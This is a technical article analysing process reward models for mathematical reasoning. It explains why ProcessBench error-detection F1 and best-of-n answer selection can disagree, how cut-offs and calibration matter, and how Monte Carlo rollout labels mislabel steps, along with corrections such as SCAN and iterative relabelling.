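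With a cut-off of 0.5, the same PRM flags no error in Solutions 1 and 2 and an error at step 3 in Solutions 3 and 4. Solution 1 is judged correctly, so C is 100%. The PRM misses the error in Solution 2 and flags the errors in Solutions 3 and 4 too late, so E, the accuracy on solutions with an error, is 0, and so is F1. The low scores at the end separate wrong answers from right ones, but ProcessBench does not measure this.

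The step-checking PRM gives the solutions minimum scores of 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and it also selects Solution 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it locates all three errors but wrongly flags step 2 of Solution 1. E is 100% but C is 0, so F1 is again 0. With the same scores and a cut-off of 0.3, step 2 of Solution 1 passes, every prediction is correct and F1 is 100.

The outcome-like PRM would also do better with a different cut-off. At 0.87, it flags step 2 in Solutions 2, 3 and 4, which is the right step to flag in two of them, and its F1 is 80. But this depends on the small gap between 0.85 and 0.90, which someone would have to know about in advance. If step 2 of Solutions 2 and 3 had scored 0.90, like the correct steps, F1 would be 0 at every cut-off. Solutions 1 and 2 would then tie for first, and best-of-4 would still succeed because both have the right answer.

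An F1 of 0 can therefore mean that the cut-off is in the wrong place or that the scores do not separate wrong steps from right ones. Adjusting the cut-off fixes only the first problem.

### One cut-off for every problem

Best-of-n needs no score cut-off. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that only relative order matters when a PRM ranks solutions, so any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. The transformation could even differ between problems, because best-of-n only compares solutions to the same problem.

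Under the minimum and final-step rules, which solution is selected depends only on the order of the step scores. Under the product rule, it also depends on their scale. Three steps at 0.8 have a product of 0.51, and five steps at 0.9 have a product of 0.59, so the longer solution wins. Halving every score keeps the steps in the same order, but the products become 0.064 and 0.018, so the shorter solution wins.

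F1 is sensitive to the scale of the scores under any rule. Suppose a PRM scores right steps 0.6 and wrong steps 0.2 on an easy problem, but 0.9 and 0.7 on a hard one. Right steps always score higher than wrong ones within each problem, so best-of-n succeeds on both, but no single cut-off separates right steps from wrong ones in both. A cut-off of 0.5 misses the errors in the hard problem, and one of 0.8 flags right steps in the easy one. If each problem has one correct solution and one flawed solution, the best possible F1 is 67.

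Calibration is the agreement between scores and actual frequencies. A PRM is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the steps it scores near 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error is a common measure of this. To compute it, researchers group predictions by score, find the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

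Park and colleagues compared two PRMs on MATH500 and on recent problems from AIME, a harder competition. They found that PRMs overestimate the chance of success, especially with weaker policy models and on harder problems outside the training data. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a PRM built on InternVL3-8B, a model that handles images and text. That PRM overestimated more on MathVision, a benchmark unlike its training data.

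However, both papers measure success as a value model does, so a high score on a correct step counts as overestimation if the policy model goes wrong later. Some of the overestimation could therefore not harm error detection. The results still show that a score's meaning can change with the problems and the policy model.

Poor calibration can be corrected on average with few labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reduced a model's step-level calibration error on ProcessBench from 0.073 to 0.011 with 100 labels. A single correction also carried over to other domains, except code.

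A PRM can be well calibrated and still fail to detect errors. If 90% of steps are correct and a PRM scores every step 0.9, its calibration error is 0, but it cannot locate any wrong steps. Park and colleagues warn that calibration measures of this kind can give a good score to a predictor that always returns the average.

Solution length also matters, because a single false alarm in a correct solution makes the prediction wrong. If a PRM wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it would pass 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 63% of correct nine-step ones. Correct solutions on ProcessBench average 5.1 steps in the GSM8K subset and 8.7 in the OlympiadBench subset, so the same accuracy per step gives a lower F1 on the harder problems.

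False alarms also make it harder to locate errors in flawed solutions. If the first error is at step 4, the PRM must pass three correct steps and then flag the fourth. If it passes each correct step 95% of the time and detects 80% of errors, its chance of locating the error is 0.95³ × 0.8, or 69%. In best-of-n, a false alarm on a correct solution does no harm if another correct solution ranks first, or if all the wrong ones still score lower.

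### How published evaluations choose the cut-off

Zheng and colleagues tuned the cut-off on the GSM8K subset for only two PRMs, both Skywork models. Tuning it on each subset instead mainly changed the accuracy on correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, switching from the GSM8K cut-off to the subset's own raised the share of correct solutions that Skywork-PRM-7B passed from 31.9% to 48.1%, but raised its accuracy on flawed solutions only from 17.9% to 18.9%. F1 rose from 22.9 to 27.1. The GSM8K cut-off was too strict for olympiad problems because this PRM scored many of their correct steps below it.

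Using a separate cut-off for each of the four subsets raises the average F1 of Skywork-PRM-7B from 42.1 to 43.9. The PRM trained on human labels has an F1 of 56.5, so better cut-offs close only about an eighth of the gap. The four-solution example therefore exaggerates how much tuning helps, at least for this PRM.

Some of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left untuned might gain more from a tuned cut-off. On Omni-MATH, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 95.0% of correct solutions but located only 4.0% of errors, which suggests that its default cut-off is too lenient and that a stricter one might help.

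The PRM trained on their own rollout labels located 12.1% of errors and passed 54.4% of correct solutions. With a stricter threshold, it would pass even fewer correct solutions. A more lenient threshold might remove some early false alarms, but the Skywork results suggest that the number of errors located would hardly change. The problem is more likely to be in the PRM's scores than in the threshold.

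In *FreePRM* (2025), raising the cut-off gradually lowers accuracy on correct solutions. Accuracy on flawed solutions first rises, because the PRM catches more errors, and then drops sharply. The drop is probably because a very strict PRM flags an early correct step before it reaches the actual error. F1 was highest at a cut-off of 0.9.

Other papers also tune on part of the benchmark, but not always the same part. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) follows *ProcessBench*'s GSM8K procedure for models trained only on outcomes. For each model, Nikulkov chose the cut-off and whether to judge a step by the difference or the ratio between the scores before and after it. Comparing a step with the previous one partly avoids the problem of scale, because a generally high or low score for the whole solution cancels out.

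*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the MATH subset instead, where the best cut-offs for its three score-based methods ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. One of them, OmegaPRM, had a best cut-off of 0.4 when the PRM was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 0.2 when it was built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so even the same training method does not produce a standard score scale.

On VisualProcessBench, a related test with images, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) chooses the cut-off for each model that maximizes F1 over the whole validation set. It also subtracts a penalty from the scores of steps the model is uncertain about, which makes those steps more likely to fall below the cut-off.

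Tuning on the GSM8K or MATH subset favours the tuned PRMs, because that subset is also a quarter of the reported average. The advantage is probably small, since only one number is tuned on 400 or 1,000 solutions. But it means that F1 scores from different papers are not strictly comparable, especially when they differ by only a few points.

PRMs that classify steps also differ in how strict they are by default. Agrawal and colleagues list results on PRMBench, another step-level benchmark, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognized 95% of right steps but only 31% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B recognized 52% of right steps and 74% of wrong ones.

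They attribute the common tendency to accept wrong steps partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, for example, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are. To correct this, they train a PRM on pairs of right and wrong next steps that follow the same partial solution. The training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't set the score below which a step counts as wrong. They still report higher F1 on ProcessBench as well as better answer selection, so learning to rank steps doesn't have to make a PRM worse at locating errors.

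### Different writers and different problems

The two tests also use different solutions. Zhang and colleagues took all their main best-of-8 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which wrote 397 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. Of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, four models with at most 8 billion parameters wrote two-thirds, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight. A PRM that is good at spotting a weak model's arithmetic slips may be worse at spotting the rarer mistakes of a specialized mathematics model.

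Olympiad problems make up two of the four ProcessBench subsets, and so half of the average F1, but OlympiadBench is one of seven benchmarks in the best-of-8 average. Grade-school problems can show clear differences between PRMs on ProcessBench, where half of the final answers are wrong. They show almost none in best-of-8, because few of them have both right and wrong answers among the eight samples. If GSM8K had more weight in the average F1, the gap between the PRM trained on rollout labels and the one trained on human labels would be smaller, because the rollout-label PRM was ahead on GSM8K.

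Best-of-n rankings of PRMs can change when only the policy model changes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* compares six PRM training methods on the same 500 MATH problems, with eight solutions per problem. ImplicitPRM, which derives step scores from a model trained on final answers, ranked first on solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 70.4%, but fifth on solutions by Mistral-7B-Instruct, at 19.0%. SCAN ranked fourth on Qwen's solutions and first on Mistral's, at 26.4%.

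The three-point gap between the two methods on Qwen's solutions could be partly chance, but the 7.4-point gap on Mistral's is harder to attribute to chance. Each PRM has only one F1 score, so a ranking by F1 can't match both best-of-n rankings.

### Which disagreements to expect from the tests alone

We can infer more about answer selection from error detection than the other way around. Suppose a PRM detects errors perfectly with a single cut-off, so every step of a correct solution scores at or above the cut-off and every flawed solution has at least one step below it. Under the minimum rule, the PRM will then select a correct solution, and so the right answer, if any candidate is fully correct. The product rule gives no such guarantee, because it can still penalize a correct solution for being long.

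A PRM can select answers well and still locate errors badly, as the outcome-like PRM shows. PRMs with nearly equal best-of-n scores may therefore have very different F1 scores. A PRM that located errors very well but selected answers badly would be more surprising. It would suggest that the rule for combining step scores was unsuitable, that the solutions in the two tests were too different, or that many right answers came from flawed solutions, which a strict PRM may score below solutions with wrong answers.

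The definitions of the two tests explain how F1 can vary while best-of-n accuracy stays almost the same, but not why the ranking would reverse, as it did in the three-label experiment. They give no reason for better error detection to make answer selection worse, except when flawed solutions reach right answers. If the Skywork results are typical, a poor cut-off cannot explain most of the F1 gaps either. The larger gaps must then come mainly from differences in how PRMs score right and wrong steps, and so from their training labels.

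## What do Monte Carlo rollout labels teach a model to predict?

Rollout labels teach a PRM to predict whether the completer would reach the right answer from a given point in a solution. This makes the PRM close to a value model. The prediction matches the step's correctness only if the completer can finish from correct steps and cannot recover from wrong ones. Real completers often fail from correct steps and recover from wrong ones. When Ding and colleagues checked rollout labels against human ones, the rollout labels put the first error in the wrong place in more than half of the solutions. In a similar check by Xie and colleagues, at least a third of the step labels were wrong.

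### The completer's chance of success

Let q be the chance that the completer reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. The soft label estimates q, and the hard label mostly shows whether q is far enough above zero for at least one sampled completion to succeed. At the last step nothing remains to complete, so the label only records whether the final answer is right.

Step 2 of the class-average solution is correct whichever model continues from it, but q is higher for a strong model than for a weak one. Xie and colleagues criticize rollouts for this reason, arguing that a step's correctness depends on the reasoning and should not change with the model that finishes the solution. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish PRMs, which judge the current step, from value models, which estimate future success. In their view, training a PRM on rollout labels in effect produces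 a value model. The terminology is not settled, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that some researchers define PRMs as value functions.

Hard labels match step correctness if the completer succeeds at least once from every correct step and never from a wrong one. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* relies on this when it treats a partial solution as correct if any completion from it succeeds, setting false positives aside.

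The paper's labelling method, OmegaPRM, also uses this assumption to save computation. It tests the midpoint of a solution first. If any completion from there succeeds, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. An eight-step solution then needs completions from three points instead of eight. But when the assumption fails, a misleading result at the midpoint sends the search into the wrong half.

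### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Step 3 of the class-average solution miscopies a score, but a completer that goes back to the problem and adds up the scores again will still reach 84. Suppose it does so 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is then

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83

so the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 in 83% of cases. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability

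0.9⁸ = 0.43

and the correct step gets a label of 0 in 43% of cases.

With more completions, the correct step is less likely to get a label of 0, but the wrong step is more likely to get a label of 1. With 16 completions, the correct step gets a 0 in 19% of cases and the wrong step gets a 1 in 97%. With 32, the figures are 3% and over 99%. Soft labels don't solve the problem either. As the number of completions grows, they approach 0.1 for the correct step and 0.2 for the wrong one, so the wrong step gets the higher label.

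This mismatch is separate from sampling noise. When q is 0.5, a soft label from eight completions typically misses it by about 0.18 in either direction. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* accounts for this noise by training on the count, k successes out of N, instead of treating the fraction as exact. That should give a better estimate of q, but even a perfect estimate would not establish whether the step is correct.

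The chance of a false zero also grows with the number of steps in a solution. If the completer succeeds 30% of the time from each of the first five steps of a correct solution, each step has a 6% chance of a false zero, and the solution has a 26% chance of at least one. Zhang et al. and Ding et al. both disregard everything after the first zero, so an early false zero also removes the correct steps that follow.

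### Rollout labels compared with human ones

Ding and colleagues measured both errors against the human labels in ProcessBench. They used Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct as completers. Each completer generated eight completions from every step, and its predicted error was the first step from which none succeeded.

They also had each completer attempt every question 16 times from the beginning, and they call the share of correct answers its self-confidence on the question. Despite the name, this measures the completer's accuracy on that question, not its certainty.

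Predicted errors that came too early clustered on questions where self-confidence was low, as we would expect from the arithmetic above. If a correct step leaves the completer's chance of success about where it was at the start, the probability of a false zero is roughly (1 − self-confidence)⁸, which is 43% at a self-confidence of 0.1, 10% at 0.25 and 0.4% at 0.5.

With the stronger Qwen completer, predictions that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions with high self-confidence, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the model's ability to correct mistakes. With the Llama completer, they were spread more evenly. On high-confidence questions, the predicted error was usually near the true one, and misses tended to be late. Larger misses were rarer. One likely reason is that a completer can repair a single mistake but fails once later steps have built on it.

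Overall, 56.2% of the labels from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% of those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct were wrong, near misses included.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels for each step in part of the PRM800K test set. With seven Qwen completers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, between 61.0% and 66.5% of the hard labels agreed with the human ones. Agreement did not increase with size, as the 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 66.5%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the share of correct steps in the test data, because a labeller that called every step correct would agree with the human labels at exactly that rate. Across PRM800K as a whole, the share is 73.1%.

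Two of their examples show how the errors carry over into a PRM trained on such labels. In the first, a solution correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the PRM scores the step 40 out of 100. In the second, a solution to a factorization problem treats 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37), but the PRM scores the step 89.

### Correcting the labels

The SCAN method of Ding and colleagues uses self-confidence to decide which labels to trust. It has three parts:

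1. The model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each question, and the share with right answers is its self-confidence. Solutions with right answers to high-confidence questions become examples of correct reasoning without any rollouts. For a ten-step solution, this saves 80 completions.
2. Wrong-answer solutions to questions above a self-confidence threshold get eight completions per step, up to the first step where all eight fail.
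3. The two steps before that point get soft labels, because the true error often lies slightly earlier. Each soft label is divided by the model's self-confidence on the question and capped at 1. Earlier steps keep hard labels.

Suppose a model's self-confidence on a question is 0.8, and step 6 is the first step from which all its completions fail. If six of eight completions succeed from step 4 and two of eight from step 5, the corrected labels are 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.94 for step 4 and 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.31 for step 5. Hard labels would be 1 for both. If the mistake was actually in step 5 and the completer repaired it twice, that step should be labeled 0, and 0.31 is much closer to that than 1 is.

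The division adjusts for the question's difficulty. If the completer is as likely to reach the correct answer from a partial solution as it was from the start, the corrected label is 1, even if the question is hard. Ding and colleagues intended the division mainly to make labels from strong and weak completers comparable.

On the ProcessBench solutions, the method lowered the share of wrong labels to 19.1% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Part of this drop presumably comes from leaving out the questions that are hard for the completer, rather than from more accurate labelling.

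The paper's headline rise in F1, from 19.9 to 59.1, is measured against Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct prompted to judge solutions, before any PRM training. A fairer comparison is between two PRMs trained the same way, with and without SCAN's corrections. The PRM trained on SCAN's labels together with QwQ-32B's had an F1 of 60.8 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 70.3%, while the one trained without the corrections reached 52.5 and 69.0%, so cleaner labels helped on both tests.

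The resulting PRMs still miss many reasoning errors. In a sample of 60 ProcessBench solutions, the SCAN PRM was right on 15 of 20 calculation errors, 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 concept or formula errors. The sample is small, so these results are only suggestive.

Xie and colleagues addressed the two label errors separately. For wrong steps with a label of 1, they gave every successful completion to a language model and asked it whether a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If one did, they counted the completion as a failure. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%.

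This filter can only change a label from 1 to 0, so the gain of 1.4 to 7.2 points, depending on the completer, roughly measures how many labels explicit self-correction had made wrong. These were a small share of all disagreements with the human labels, since around 30% of labels still disagreed after filtering. The remaining disagreements may include repairs that a completer makes without mentioning them, correct steps from which every completion failed, and mistakes by the human labellers.

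To correct the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues retrained the PRM three times. Each time, they replaced any label that differed from the PRM's score by more than a margin, which they narrowed from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. This works only if the PRM is right more often than the label when the two disagree strongly. If the PRM has learned a consistent mistake, relabeling will reinforce it.

With the same 128,000 solutions, F1 rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 after retraining. Best-of-8 accuracy on solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%. The final PRM barely improved on majority voting, which scored 75.8%.

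### Opposite failures on the same problems

If a PRM behaves like a value model, it should give low scores to correct steps on hard problems, because the completer often fails to reach the right answer from those steps. It would then reject more correct solutions as problems get harder. The two accuracies behind each F1 score in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues provide a way to check this prediction. The first number in each cell is the percentage of errors located exactly, and the second is the percentage of fully correct solutions accepted.

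| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 samples | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 |
| Judge | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| Human | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

As expected, the PRM trained on the team's own rollout labels accepts 91.2% of correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 41.3% on OlympiadBench. The acceptance rate of the PRM trained on human labels falls much less, from 95.3% to 87.3%. False alarms are probably also much of the reason the first PRM fails to locate errors on olympiad problems.

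The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data fails in the opposite way. It accepts 93.8% of correct OlympiadBench solutions but locates only 7.4% of errors, because it marks nearly everything as correct. Both PRMs started from the same base model and were trained on hard labels with eight completions per step, so knowing that a PRM was trained on rollout labels is not enough to predict which way it will fail.

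One possible explanation is the completers' training data. *Math-Shepherd* fine-tuned its completer on MetaMath, a dataset of questions adapted from the GSM8K and MATH training problems, then used it to label solutions to problems from those same training sets. A completer trained on versions of a problem may recover the answer even after a wrong step, which would make the labels too lenient. This is a guess, and it does not fit all the evidence. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B accepts only 71.1% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, so the base model or training details must matter too.

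The other PRMs trained on plain rollout labels resemble the first case. The acceptance rates of the two RLHFlow models fall from about 99% on GSM8K to 43% and 51% on OlympiadBench, and that of Xie and colleagues' uncorrected PRM falls from 92.7% to 60.1%. But QwQ-32B-Preview, which had no PRM training, also drops from 95.3% to 54.6%, so such a fall does not prove that a model learned from rollouts.

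Correcting the labels helps a PRM locate errors but doesn't seem to help it accept correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, SCAN-Base locates 44.9% of errors, more than the PRM trained on human labels, but accepts only 45.4% of correct solutions. Xie and colleagues' two corrections raised the share of errors located from 12.6% to 35.8%, while the acceptance rate stayed at about 60%. SCAN-Base and the PRM trained on human labels started from the same model and learned only from MATH problems, so neither the base model nor unfamiliar problems can explain why SCAN-Base rejects so many more correct solutions. The most likely reason is that its scores still reflect how hard the problem is for the completer, although the solutions in the two training sets came from different models, which could also contribute.

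On GSM8K, where problems are easy, the PRM trained on 860,000 rollout samples locates more errors (62.3%) than the one trained on human labels (53.1%). This does not fit the simple account of label errors, in which self-correction is most common on easy problems and teaches a PRM to overlook errors. False zeros on hard problems seem to do more damage than missed errors on easy ones.

### Hard labels, soft labels and stricter thresholds

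Soft labels keep more information because they distinguish a step with one successful rollout from a step with eight. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses them for this reason to train a PRM on about 200,000 solutions. It argues that uncertain labels near 0.5 reduce overfitting because they affect training less. But a soft label of 0.5 trains the PRM to output 0.5, which is the usual cut-off for an error. If the step was correct but hard to continue from, the PRM learns to treat it as doubtful.

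Zhang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels in three experiments. In a preliminary test, the PRM trained on hard labels had a best-of-8 accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 64.4% for the PRM trained on soft labels, and both had an F1 of 40.2. The hard-label PRM was trained with classification and the soft-label PRM with regression, so the labels may not account for the whole gap in accuracy.

With three million samples, Zhang and colleagues again found little difference between hard and soft labels. When they kept only the 1.5 million samples where rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the error, hard labels did much better on both tests. They suggest that noise had hidden the difference before. In their view, soft labels make right and wrong steps harder to distinguish because many fully correct steps get a value below 1, and eight completions are too few to estimate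 that value precisely.

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, using soft labels for only the two steps before the predicted error worked best. Using either hard labels or soft labels for every step led to severe noise.

Hard labels need not treat a single success as enough. A researcher could require two, four or all eight completions to succeed before a step counts as correct. Here is how often three kinds of step would get the wrong label with eight completions:

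| Successes required | Wrong step, repaired 20% of the time | Correct step, 50% success | Correct step, 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.4% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% | 81% |
| 4 | 6% | 36% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 0% | 99.6% | 100% |

A stricter rule removes the lenient errors but soon labels correct steps as wrong. This trade-off explains why PRMs became worse at both tasks each time Zhang and colleagues made the threshold stricter. They recommend counting a step as correct if any completion succeeds. The result fits the view that false zeros are the more harmful error, at least for Qwen completers and the mixture of problems in that experiment. It also shows that a stricter threshold can't remove the effect of self-correction without mislabeling correct steps.

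### The case for predicting success

Some researchers want a PRM to predict whether a step will lead to a correct answer. *Math-Shepherd* defines a step's quality this way, arguing that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a sound conclusion. The paper acknowledges that this definition introduces noise but finds it useful for training.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that the reward for a step should help the model reach the right final answer, and that judging mathematical correctness may not be the best way to do this. A policy model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while it explores ways to solve a problem, and a strict check for correctness would discourage them.

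A search program that extends partial solutions has to estimate which ones are worth continuing, and a correct step can still lead to a dead end. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes two kinds of score used in search, one for the likelihood of reaching a correct solution and one for the immediate reward of a single step.

Zhang and colleagues tested search by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct propose eight continuations at each step and keeping the one that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored highest. Accuracy averaged 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when an outcome reward model of the same size chose among eight complete solutions. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and that value models are particularly well suited to search.

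Setlur and colleagues do not defend q itself as the reward, however. They prefer the change in q that a step brings about, which they call progress:

progress = q after the step − q before the step

In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20, but the second starts from a less promising partial solution. A search that ranks partial solutions by q alone keeps the first and drops the second. Subtracting the value before the step separates the quality of the step from the promise of the partial solution it started from. It also removes some of the effect of problem difficulty, because a correct step on a hard problem may leave a low q unchanged and so count as neutral.

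The labels also depend on the choice of completer. A very strong completer succeeds whether it starts before or after almost any step, and a very weak one fails either way, so neither one's results distinguish useful steps from useless ones. Setlur and colleagues recommend a completer that differs from the policy model and succeeds more often after the policy model's better steps. Sometimes a weaker model than the policy model works. Ding and colleagues reached a similar rule for labels, that the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem.

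Setlur and colleagues found that, with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, search guided by progress was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions, for the same computation. Rewarding progress in reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 6%. These results are good evidence for preferring progress to outcome rewards in both uses. They don't show whether progress is a better reward than step correctness, because the comparison was with outcome reward models, or whether it can locate errors for a reader.

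A PRM could also learn to predict step correctness and the chance of reaching the right answer as separate targets. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains a model called BiRM on both labels for each step. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judges whether the step is correct. For the chance of reaching the right answer, the paper considers rollouts and a method that needs less compute, which labels every step by whether the final answer is correct. A model trained on these final-answer labels still learns to predict the outcome from a partial solution, even though the steps weren't labelled individually.

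## Do these models judge a solution by its final step?

Some PRMs may judge a solution mostly by its final step, but the evidence is weak, and it is unclear whether rollout labels are the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that four of eleven PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They concluded that such PRMs have shifted from checking steps towards judging outcomes, as an ORM does. However, two of those four were not trained on rollout labels, and three PRMs that were trained on them gave the final step the lowest score in fewer than 18% of solutions. A low score can also be correct when the final step gives a wrong answer.

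### The last label is an outcome label

The rollout label on the last step records only whether the final answer is right, which is the same label an ORM learns from. It is the only rollout label that does not depend on the completer's ability, so it has none of the errors that affect labels on earlier steps. Two surveys, *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), note that rollout labels in general depend on the final answer, even though they apply to single steps.

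A PRM that learns from one clean label and several noisy ones could plausibly end up predicting answers better than it checks steps, but this argument doesn't apply equally to every dataset. Zhang and colleagues drop all steps after the first label of 0. If no completion from step 3 of the class-average solution reaches 84, they drop steps 4 and 5, including the label on the wrong answer of 83.33. A final step labeled 0 stays in the data only if the completer reached the right answer at least once from every earlier step. The training data therefore probably contain few final steps with wrong answers, so the PRM has less opportunity to learn that such steps deserve low scores.

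### How one low score decides the selection

The lowest step score decides the selection under the minimum rule and usually has the most influence under the product rule. A single step at 0.05 lowers the product about as much as 58 steps at 0.95. When no step scores very low, the product rule can still select a solution whose lowest score is below another's. For example, a solution with nine steps at 1.0 and one at 0.4 has a product of 0.4, so it beats a solution with ten steps at 0.9, which has a product of 0.35.

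According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, best-of-n and first-error detection already share the principle that a single bad step is enough to judge a solution wrong. In best-of-n, that step can be the last one, as when the outcome-like PRM in the four-solution example scored the solutions with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that some real PRMs have come to resemble that PRM.

### Where the lowest score falls

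As evidence, the researchers counted how often each PRM gave its lowest step score to the last step in the best-of-8 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| PRM | Source of training labels | Lowest score on the final step (% of solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | final answers | 54.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | final answers | 52.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | rollouts | 44.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | – | 42.2 |
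| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | – | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | rollouts and judge | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | rollouts and judge | 17.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | rollouts | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | rollouts | 9.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | rollouts | 9.1 |

The paper gives no chance baseline for these percentages. Correct ProcessBench solutions average about five to nine steps. If the solutions behind these percentages are similar in length, a PRM that scored steps at random would give the last step the lowest score roughly 11% (nine steps) to 20% (five steps) of the time. The four highest percentages are well above that range, and the two lowest are slightly below it.

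The training labels do not explain the order. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd were both trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, but their shares are 44.5% and 9.8%. They started from different base models, and Zhang and colleagues may have dropped the steps after the first step labeled 0 when they trained the Qwen model, which would remove many outcome labels. The EurusPRM models have the highest shares, although their training used no rollouts. Their developers trained an ORM on labels for whole solutions and derived the step scores from it. The PRM trained on human labels also has a higher share than three of the four PRMs trained only on rollouts.

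Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that most developers optimize their PRMs for best-of-n, which rewards getting the answer right, and that this pushes PRMs towards judging outcomes. That could happen if developers choose data and training settings by their best-of-n results. But the paper doesn't compare a PRM optimized for best-of-n with an otherwise identical one that isn't. The eleven PRMs differ in base model, training data and training method, so any of these could explain the differences in their results.

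A low share isn't evidence of step checking either. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B have the three lowest shares and the three lowest F1 scores of the eleven. Across all eleven, the rank correlation between the share and F1, calculated here, is 0.23. If judging by the final step were the main cause of poor error detection, the correlation should be clearly negative. *PRMBench* (2025) suggests why the RLHFlow models do badly. It found that RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B was right on over 95% of correct steps, but that it and ReasonEval-7B averaged only 17% on wrong ones. If a PRM accepts nearly every step, there is no particular reason for its lowest score to fall on the last one.

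### A low final score can be correct

Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of the class-average solution the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first step it flags is step 3, which contains the error. Its lowest score is on step 5, because the wrong answer there is the clearest sign of a mistake. This solution would therefore count towards the share of outcome-like judgements, even though the PRM located the error.

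Judging a solution by its final step is close to what some developers want. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents a PRM whose scores drop at the first error and stay low on every later step, and describes this as precisely identifying the error. If all the later scores are low, small and unimportant differences determine which one is lowest.

If a PRM predicted final answers perfectly, the last step would have the lowest score, or tie for it, in every solution with a wrong answer and in no solution with a right one. The share of solutions whose last step scores lowest would then equal the share of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often a single attempt by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is right, but for a related model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report 57.4% for one attempt and 62.5% for majority voting. If the gap is the same for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a rough estimate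 is that its single attempts are right about 61% of the time and wrong about 39% of the time, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

The shares for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (44.5%) and Skywork-PRM-7B (42.2%) are near that figure, so they are compatible with good outcome prediction. They are also compatible with other patterns, because the count does not separate right answers from wrong ones. EurusPRM-Stage1's share of 54.6% is too high for outcome prediction alone. Even if the model gave the last step the lowest score in every wrong-answer solution, it must have done the same in about a quarter of the right-answer solutions, which an ORM should not do.

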